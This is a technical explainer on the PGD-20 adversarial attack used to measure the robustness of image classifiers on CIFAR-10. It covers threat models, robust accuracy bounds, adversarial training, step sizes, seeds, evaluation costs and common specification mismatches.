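# PGD-20: measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers with a 20-step attack, and what repeating the attack changes

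## What a PGD-20 score is meant to measure

PGD-20 is a common test of how well an image classifier withstands small, deliberate changes to its input. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, an optimisation method that runs here for 20 steps on each test image to find a slight change that makes the classifier err. The score is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the 20-step version as their hardest test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They chose it because other settings did not lower the score much further. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still lists PGD-20, beside a 100-step version and stricter attacks.

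A PGD-20 score is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, which nobody can compute exactly in general. Papers often report the score as the "robust accuracy" itself.

### The classifier and its gradient

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier $f$ turns this list $x$ into ten scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest logit.

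To attack the classifier one needs a single number that rises as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write for an image with true class $y$ as

$$L(f(x),y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}\exp\big(f(x)_i-f(x)_y\big)\Big).$$

When the true class leads by a wide margin, every exponential is close to zero and so is the loss. But the loss is only a loose guide to whether the answer is correct. With ten classes, an answer is always correct if its loss is below log 2 (about 0.69) and always wrong if its loss is above log 10 (about 2.30), but it can be either if its loss is between those values.

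An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and differentiates this loss with respect to the image, whereas training differentiates it with respect to the weights. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value goes up. For a small change $\delta$, the loss becomes roughly $L(x)+\langle\nabla_x L,\delta\rangle$. If no colour value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, this approximate loss increases most when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, the increase is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Because that sum has 3,072 terms, tiny changes to each value can add up to a large change in the output. The approximation holds only near the starting point, so PGD takes many smaller steps and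 recomputes the gradient at each one.

### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A classifier's measured robustness depends on that limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who tests a defence to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

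For PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 the goal is usually any wrong answer at all. The capability is a perturbation budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is its largest single entry, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. (Mądry and colleagues give the same budget as $\varepsilon = 8$, because they leave the pixels unscaled.)

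The attacker has white-box access, meaning access to the full model and its weights, and can therefore compute exact gradients. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to an attacker who knows everything implies robustness to one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

PGD searches for the worst case because random noise can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. Such a search drastically lowers the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network in the standard way to 95.2% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 3.5%. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*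 (2026) reports that a conventionally trained model classified none of 10,000 attacked images correctly at the larger budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, with three random starts per image.

The budget is a convention. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses established values small enough that no allowed change to an image should change its true label. A real attacker has no reason to respect such a limit, and could rotate the picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but argue that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence about attacks outside the budget than a low score is.

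### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of data points on which the classifier is right for all allowed perturbations. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, that is

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i+\delta \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big],$$

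where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. (The changed image must also keep its colour values between 0 and 1.) One bad point anywhere in the allowed set costs the model the whole image.

The allowed set includes the unchanged image, because $\delta=0$ satisfies any budget. An image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack therefore counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% clean and 45.8% under PGD-20. Out of every 1,000 test images, it got 127 wrong before the attack and another 415 wrong under attack, leaving 458 correct. Dividing those 458 by only the 873 initially correct images would give 52.5% for the same model and attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether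 an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image, so the denominator is worth checking.

A smaller error can arise if the scoring code checks only the attacked version of each image. The classifier may get a clean image wrong but happen to get the attacked version right, and the code would then wrongly count that image as a success. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* avoids this in its combined score by including the clean prediction in the worst case for each image.

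Computing $R(f)$ by brute force is infeasible. Even if each colour value could take only the 17 whole brightness levels within the budget, a single image would have about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. Cleverer methods exploit the network's structure, but hardness results limit them too. Most of these results concern networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no efficient algorithm can handle every case unless P = NP, which few expect. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a corresponding hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

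*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network, even after small random changes to the network's weights. The hard cases are therefore not all unusual arrangements of weights that a little noise would make easy to verify. This doesn't prove that the networks people actually train are hard to verify, but in practice they often are. Melis and colleagues ran a leading verifier on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and it proved none of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds.

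So researchers attack instead. Suppose an attack returns one perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image. The case for an upper bound takes two lines:

- If the classifier errs on $x_i+\delta_i$, the indicator for image $i$ is 0, and the example in hand proves it.
- If the classifier is still right on $x_i+\delta_i$, the indicator may be 1 or 0, since some other point of the allowed set may fool it.

An attack can thus miss a vulnerable image but cannot succeed on a robust one. If $A(f)$ is the share of images that survive the attack, then robust accuracy $R(f)$ satisfies $R(f)\le A(f)$ for any attack. When the attack is a fully specified PGD-20, $A(f)$ is the PGD-20 accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* instead defines robust accuracy as the share of images still classified correctly under a fixed attack. This shorthand is convenient, but it gives a model a separate robust accuracy for each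 attack.

Of two valid attacks on the same model, the one with the lower score gives the better estimate. An attack is valid if every perturbation stays within the budget and the attack is run on the model whose score is reported. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% on their network with 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% with 20. Both figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, so it is at most 45.8%, and averaging them would make no sense.

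An upper bound can also be far above the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, reduced this to 18.50%, and another attack with more random starts reduced it to 7.40%. The published figure was therefore nearly useless as an estimate, although all three figures were correct upper bounds.

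A certificate gives a lower bound on the same quantity: the share of images for which a verifier has proved that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. On a CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained with verification in mind, the certified share was 35.84% and the AutoAttack score was 36.69%, so the true value lies within a range of less than one percentage point. This training reduced accuracy, and the network classified only 53.69% of clean images correctly. Most models have no useful certificate, which leaves only the upper bound. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average AutoAttack score of 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 75.28%.

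### Adversarial training

Most of the models that people test with PGD-20 have met something like it before. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training images with attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of that loss over the data. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with 7 steps of PGD during training and used 20 steps for testing.

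During training, as in testing, PGD finds a high-loss point that may not be the highest, so it underestimates the worst-case loss. Testing a model with an attack similar to the one it trained against raises another concern. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to its training attack, for instance by making its gradients uninformative, and that the same attack will then probably overstate the defence's robustness.

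### Two seeds

Randomness enters a PGD-20 score in two places, and each has its own seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices.

The training seed fixes the random choices made in training: typically the initial weights, the order of the images, the random crops and flips and, in adversarial training, the starting points of the training attacks. A different training seed produces a different model, which people loosely call another "trained seed". The attack seed is used only after the model is trained. PGD usually starts at a random point inside the allowed set, and the attack seed fixes those starting points.

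For a finished model with weights $\theta$, robust accuracy $R(\theta)$ is a single fixed number, though it may be hard to find. The attack seed $s$ affects only the measurement $A(\theta,s)$, and $R(\theta)\le A(\theta,s)$ for every $s$. One may therefore try several attack seeds and keep the lowest score, since it is the closest to $R(\theta)$. A new training seed, however, changes $R(\theta)$ itself, so the lowest score among five trained models gives no new information about the other four.

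How much models trained with different seeds vary depends on the measure. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and varied only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a budget of 0.007, a verifier could certify a mean of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify within the limit of five minutes per image, so true robustness could well vary less. Attack scores can vary far less too. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack over four training runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

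### Four things people call repeating the attack

With two seeds in play, plus the option of saving the attacked images, "we repeated the PGD-20 attack" can describe four different procedures.

An exact replay runs the same attack on the same saved model with the same random numbers, to check whether a second person gets the same result as the first. A re-run from new random starts keeps the model and the recipe but changes the attack seed, which shows how much the score depended on the starting points and whether the first run missed any vulnerable images. A re-run on another trained seed applies the recipe, with newly computed gradients, to a model from a second training run, to test whether the training method gives similar scores across runs or the first model's score was just luck. Transfer tries the adversarial images saved from one model on a different model, without computing new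 gradients, and counts how many fool that model as well.

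## Running the attack step by step

All four procedures begin by running PGD-20 on one model. The attack treats each test image separately, so it is enough to follow a single image $x$ with true class $y$. Here the budget $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and the step size $\alpha$ is 2/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

1. Draw a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for each of the 3,072 colour values, add it to the image and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the start, $x^{(0)}$.
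2. Run the classifier on the current image and compute the cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value.
4. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry: +1, −1 or, in the rare case of an exact zero, 0.
5. Move each colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
6. Project. Wherever a colour value now differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, set it to exactly $\varepsilon$ away.
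7. Clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 1.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until the image has had 20 updates.
9. Run the classifier on the final image, $x^{(20)}$, and count it as correct if the prediction is still $y$.

The share of test images that come out correct is the PGD-20 accuracy.

Steps 2 to 7 make up one update, which in symbols is

$$x^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big),\qquad t=0,1,\dots,19.$$

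Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ updates, $f$ is the classifier, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient at $x^{(t)}$. The sign function acts on each entry separately. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ replaces a point with the nearest point in the box of images within $\varepsilon$ of the original, by limiting the $i$-th value to between $x_i-\varepsilon$ and $x_i+\varepsilon$. The final clip keeps the image valid by limiting every value to between 0 and 1. It can't push a value outside the budget, because the original value is also in that range, so clipping only moves a value towards it.

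The open-source attack library torchattacks implements the update in this order. Its defaults are a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255, a random start and 10 steps, so anyone who wants PGD-20 has to set the number of steps to 20. The function returns only the last image, so the user has to do the scoring separately.

Many CIFAR-10 networks expect normalised inputs, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation of about 0.2. The secml-torch tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* puts this step inside the model, so that the attack works on raw pixels. If someone normalises the images first and then applies a budget of 8/255 to the normalised values, the attack can change the raw pixels by only about 1.6/255, and the score will look far too good.

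### Why "descent" climbs, and why it uses the sign

The attack is called gradient descent even though it raises the loss $L$, because raising $L$ is the same as lowering $-L$. Mądry and colleagues describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. The targeted version, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, does lower a loss, which in secml-torch is the loss for the target class. PGD-20 scores normally come from the untargeted version, which accepts any wrong answer.

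Each update uses the sign of the gradient because, as with the full budget, the limit on movement applies to each colour value separately. To a first approximation, moving a colour value changes the loss by its gradient entry times the move. Moving one value does not reduce how far another can move, so the loss rises most when every value moves the full distance $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

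For example, if two values have gradient entries 4 and 1 and $\alpha=2$, the sign step moves both values by 2 and raises the loss by about 8 + 2 = 10. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that no value moves by more than 2, moves them by 2 and 0.5 and raises the loss by only about 8.5.

Taking the sign of the gradient also makes the step size simpler to choose, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using it. A signed step always has the same length, even though input gradients vary greatly in size between models and images.

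The sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a huge gradient moves no further than one with a negligible gradient. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary PGD with a version that uses the raw gradient instead of the sign. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for seven steps with a budget of 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each version. Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 43.19%, while the raw-gradient version was slightly weaker and reduced it to 44.54%. Ordinary PGD left 86.9% of the pixels at the edge of the budget, compared with 59.1% for the raw-gradient version, which hardly moved many pixels from their starting point.

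Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to the projection, which cuts off large moves at every step and so loses the raw gradient's magnitudes. Their own variant keeps an unclipped running total of the raw gradients and clips only the copy that goes into the classifier. It reached 42.88%, so the sign isn't indispensable, but the gain over ordinary PGD on this network was only 0.3 points. They also offer a theorem for networks with one hidden layer to explain why large moves help. The theorem puts an upper limit on a step's gain based on how far the perturbation moves, but it doesn't show that larger moves gain more.

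### One pixel through 20 steps

This example tracks the offset of one colour value from its original, in units of 1/255. The budget allows offsets from −8 to 8, each step moves the value by 2, and the random start is −5. The example assumes that the gradient for this value stays positive throughout.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
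| Offset | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The seventh step would take the offset to 9, and the projection sets it back to 8. Each of the remaining 13 steps tries to move it to 10 and ends at 8 again. (A value whose original brightness was 252 would stop sooner, at an offset of 3, because 255 is the largest valid brightness.)

Even from the farthest start, −8, a colour value can cross the whole box in eight steps. If no gradient sign ever changed, every colour value would reach its final position by step eight, and the other 12 steps would do nothing. The attack would then end at the same point as a single jump of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, so the random start and the small steps would make no difference.

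The later steps matter only for values whose gradient sign changes, so any advantage over that single jump has to come from those changes. The gradient at one pixel depends on all the other pixels, so the sign for a value at 8 can reverse when its neighbours change. The next step then moves the value to 6. If the sign turns positive again, the value returns to 8. If it stays negative, the value reaches −8 after eight such steps.

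Seven steps of this size cover a distance of 14, less than the box's full width of 16. A value that should end at 8 but starts below −6 therefore can't reach it, and with a uniform random start this affects one value in eight. Twenty steps are enough to cross the box, with some left over to correct wrong moves.

### From one step to 20

The single jump is older than PGD. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

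$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x),y).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For a linear classifier, FGSM's single jump finds the worst allowed change exactly. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% at a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are only roughly linear, but the method worked on them too. A convolutional network got 87.15% of attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong at a budget of 0.1, on preprocessed images whose scale differs from the usual one.

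Two years later Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) split the jump into small steps in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Their basic iterative method starts at the unchanged image, moves each value by one brightness level at a time, recomputes the gradient and clips after every step. For a budget of $\varepsilon$ brightness levels they ran $\min(\varepsilon+4,\,1.25\,\varepsilon)$ steps, or 10 steps for a budget of 8. They chose this number heuristically, as enough steps to reach the edge of the box but few enough to keep the computation manageable on many images.

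On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the iterative method fooled the classifier more often than FGSM for budgets below 48 levels. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer changes that iteration finds. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, whether or not that helps.

Mądry and colleagues used the same update in 2017 but started from a random point in the box. Yang and colleagues note that this random start distinguishes PGD from the basic iterative method. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's group trained with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each and tested with up to 20 steps. Their results for three versions of the same wide network, on all 10,000 test images, show why testing with one step isn't enough.

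| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Seven steps of PGD reduce the second network's accuracy to zero, although it would be by far the most robust of the three if judged by FGSM alone. Its accuracy is even higher on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of adversarial examples, and the network can overfit to them during training.

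The PGD-trained network's accuracy declines gradually. FGSM lowers it from 87.3% to 56.1%, PGD-7 by another 6.1 points, and PGD-20 by another 4.2 points (420 images). PGD-7 and PGD-20 differ only in the number of steps, so comparing them shows the effect of adding steps better than comparing FGSM with PGD-7, which also start from different points.

Mądry and colleagues say they stopped at 20 steps because other settings hardly lowered accuracy further. They observed this on their own networks and didn't derive a general rule from it. They also used 40 and 100 steps on MNIST, and they ran 100 steps on both datasets when they varied the budget.

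Twenty steps nevertheless remained a common choice. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) describes its test as the standard PGD attack, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The step size varied more. That paper used 0.007, close to 2/255, and found 0.003, which some earlier work had used, less effective.

### What happens along the way

A final score doesn't show at which steps accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues ran seven steps of ordinary PGD on their CIFAR-10 network and, after each step, measured its accuracy and the share of pixels changed by the maximum amount the budget allows.

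| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.51% | 52.80% | 46.74% | 44.89% | 43.84% | 43.43% | 43.19% |
| Pixels at the edge | 31.7% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 78.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% |

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came in the first three or four steps. The seventh step caused about 24 more images in 10,000 to be misclassified. Pixels also reached the limit of the allowed change faster at first than they would with steps of 2/255, because Yang and colleagues had chosen the step size that made the seven-step attack strongest.

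In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 published robust models. They started from the unchanged image and allowed up to 1,000 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, which is 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On every model, the median successful attack needed two or three steps. The averages ranged from about three to eight because a minority of images needed many more.

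On the images that survived, by contrast, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD often entered a loop at the edge of the box, typically with the perturbation alternating between two points. PGD involves no randomness after its start, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever, and further steps are provably useless.

A typical PGD-20 run on a surviving image ends before the attack has converged, while the perturbation is still changing. On the three CIFAR-10 models, half of the surviving images needed at least 442, 40 and 33 steps respectively before the run began to repeat itself (or reached its limit). The changes after step 20 may achieve nothing.

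In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the independent researcher Dhairysheel Durgule recorded quantities at all 20 steps to find which ones indicate how robust a model is. Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. One version was trained on clean images only, and the other two on a mixture of clean and PGD-20 images, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. The step size was a quarter of the budget, the same ratio as 2/255 to 8/255. Durgule measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with three random starts each.

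| Training | Clean | PGD-20 at 0.1 | PGD-20 at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With attacks at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| With attacks at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

To record the attack step by step, Durgule ran it from one random start on 3,000 images per model, all of which the model initially classified correctly. The mean loss rose quickly and levelled off before step 20 in all three models. The two adversarially trained models had similar curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at the budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the mean loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

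Durgule thought the number of steps to failure, meaning the first step at which the prediction is wrong, separated the models better. The clean-trained model mostly failed at the first update. The model trained at 0.1 had failures spread over many steps, and the model trained at 0.2 classified a large group of images correctly through the last step.

I would be wary of the contrast with the loss curves, though.

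The loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained models have similar accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so their loss curves ought to be similar too. The 60-point gap appears only at a budget of 0.2, and the paper has no loss curves for that budget.

The same accuracies limit what measuring steps to failure can add. At 0.1, about 85% of the initially correct images on one model and 89% on the other never fail. By construction, the share of images that never fail in 20 steps is also almost the same as PGD-20 accuracy, so the measure adds only the timing of the failures.

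Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more relevant to the one-pixel example. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Between successive gradients at the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. On the second model, the gradient after one update was nearly unrelated to the one before it, probably because many pixels' signs had already flipped. A single jump would have kept following the original directions after they were out of date.

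Durgule acknowledges that these results come from one small architecture and one simple dataset. The budgets are also three and six times as large as 8/255, so the timings may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

### What a run costs

Each update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Attacking 10,000 images with 20 steps therefore takes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes, plus 10,000 forward passes to classify the final images. With batches of 100 images, a graphics processor carries out 2,000 batch updates. FGSM needs a twentieth of the gradient computations, and each additional random start requires another full run.

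One round of ordinary training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 50,000 forward and backward passes, and a PGD-20 test takes about four times as many. Adversarial training with a 7-step attack needs eight forward and backward passes per image, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, or 400,000 per round. Testing the finished model once with PGD-20 therefore takes about half as much computation as one round of its training.

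Much of the computation in the test is unnecessary, because images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack already count as failures, and an image needs no further steps once the attack has succeeded on it. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD implementations in three popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, run every step even in these cases.

The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues illustrates the possible saving. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassifies 1,270 without any attack, the attack breaks 4,150, and 4,580 survive. If the broken images took five steps on average, slightly more than Doldo and colleagues found on their CIFAR-10 models, the run would need about 112,000 updates instead of 200,000. About four-fifths of the 112,000 would go to the surviving images.

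Stopping early changes the scoring slightly. An image then counts as broken if any of its 20 updated versions fools the classifier, whereas the procedure above checks only the last one. With the same starting points, stopping early can therefore lower the score but never raise it.

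## Specifying the attack so that two runs are the same

The name PGD-20 specifies only the method and the number of steps, so a results table could use it for any of the following three attacks. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* runs 20 steps with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) runs 20 steps of $0.15\,\varepsilon$ with the basic iterative method, which has no random start. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the widely used adversarial training method TRADES, uses a 20-step attack under the name FGSM-20.

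Two runs are the same attack only if they use the same budget, loss, step size, number of steps, start, restarts, scoring rule, model mode and random numbers. Even small differences in the resulting scores can matter. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has eight models with AutoAttack scores between 52.8% and 53.8%, so a shift of a few tenths of a point is enough to reorder them.

### The allowed set

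The usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314, but some papers round it to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. Every change to an image allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 8/255, so a model's robust accuracy is at least as high at 0.031, and its PGD-20 accuracy normally is too. The difference is probably small. RobustBench marks seven models, including the TRADES one, as using 0.031 instead of 8/255. Saving the attacked images as ordinary picture files can also push them outside the rounded budget, because a colour value that has moved by 7.9 brightness levels is rounded to a move of 8.

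The choice of norm matters far more. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size of a change is its straight-line length over all 3,072 colour values, and Croce and colleagues use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A change that moves every value by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. For $\ell_2$ attacks, Mądry and colleagues also step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign. Budgets also vary between datasets. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, so a PGD-20 score there usually comes from an attack that can change each value by only half as much.

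A budget has to be read against the pixel scale, and mixing up the 0-to-1 and 0-to-255 scales produces extreme scores. A budget of 8 on pixels between 0 and 1 lets the attack replace the whole image, so accuracy falls to almost zero. If the budget is 8/255 but the pixels run from 0 to 255, the attack can hardly change anything, and accuracy stays close to the clean figure. Normalising the images outside the model, as described earlier, is a harder mistake to notice because the score still looks plausible.

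### Step size

In $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, a colour value can travel at most $K\alpha$, and it needs $2\varepsilon$ to cross the whole box.

| 20-step recipe | Budget | Step size | Distance covered, in box widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's CIFAR-10 test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 2.5 |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* | $\varepsilon$ | $0.15\,\varepsilon$ | 1.5 |
| Mądry's rule, applied to 20 steps | 8/255 | 1/255 | 1.25 |
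| TRADES evaluation | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.97 |

The rule in the third row comes from a separate experiment where Mądry and colleagues ran 100 steps of size $2.5\,\varepsilon/100$. They chose this size so that the attack could reach the edge of the allowed set from any starting point and still move along it. For 20 steps, the same rule gives a step size of $2.5\times(8/255)/20=1/255$.

The TRADES evaluation cannot quite move a colour value across the whole box, because 20 steps of 0.003 cover 0.060 and the box is 0.062 wide. With a uniform random start, this puts the far edge out of reach for only about 3% of colour values. A more serious problem is that too few steps are left for corrections. A value that starts at the original brightness needs 11 steps to reach the edge. If its gradient then changes sign, the remaining nine steps move it back by 0.027, not quite to where it started. With steps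 of 2/255, the same value reaches the edge in four steps and can cross the whole box in another eight, with eight steps left.

How much this weakens the attack depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 steps instead of 20 on their main TRADES network, accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%, or 18 images in 10,000. The 20-step run therefore can't have missed many adversarial examples through its short reach that a longer run of the same attack would have found. But *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* found steps of 0.003 less effective than larger ones, so 0.003 isn't a safe default.

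A much smaller step can make PGD weaker than single-step FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) showed this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, using a small neural network that detects intrusions from tables of network-traffic data. They scaled each of the 43 features to a standard deviation of 1, always ran PGD for ten steps, and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30.

| Attack | FGSM | PGD, step 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
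|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.713 | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.724 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM at a step size between 0.02 and 0.05. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since ten steps must be at least 0.03 each to cover the largest budget of 0.30. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute PGD's weakness at smaller steps to clipping at small budgets, and they write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30, when the total is 0.10. They also describe the effect as specific to standardised tabular data, but steps too short to reach the edge of the budget would weaken an attack on images for the same reason. The accuracies are specific to their data, so we should not expect the same gaps on CIFAR-10.

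Steps can also be too large. With $\alpha=2\varepsilon$, every colour value jumps from one edge of the box to the other whenever its gradient changes sign, so the attack never tests the values in between. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) argues against any fixed step size, because the best value varies between models and the loss tends to level off after a few steps. Its variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them when progress stalls.

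### Three losses

The attack tries to maximize a chosen loss, and three choices are common. Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $y$ is the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits.

$$\text{Cross-entropy}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\text{Margin}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The first is another form of the loss from the earlier sections. The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides a margin by the spread of the top logits so that multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.

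Suppose the true class has a logit of 6, the next two classes have 4 and 1, and the other seven have 0. A second classifier multiplies all of the first one's logits by ten, so it makes the same predictions.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.148 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Logits times ten | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.4 |

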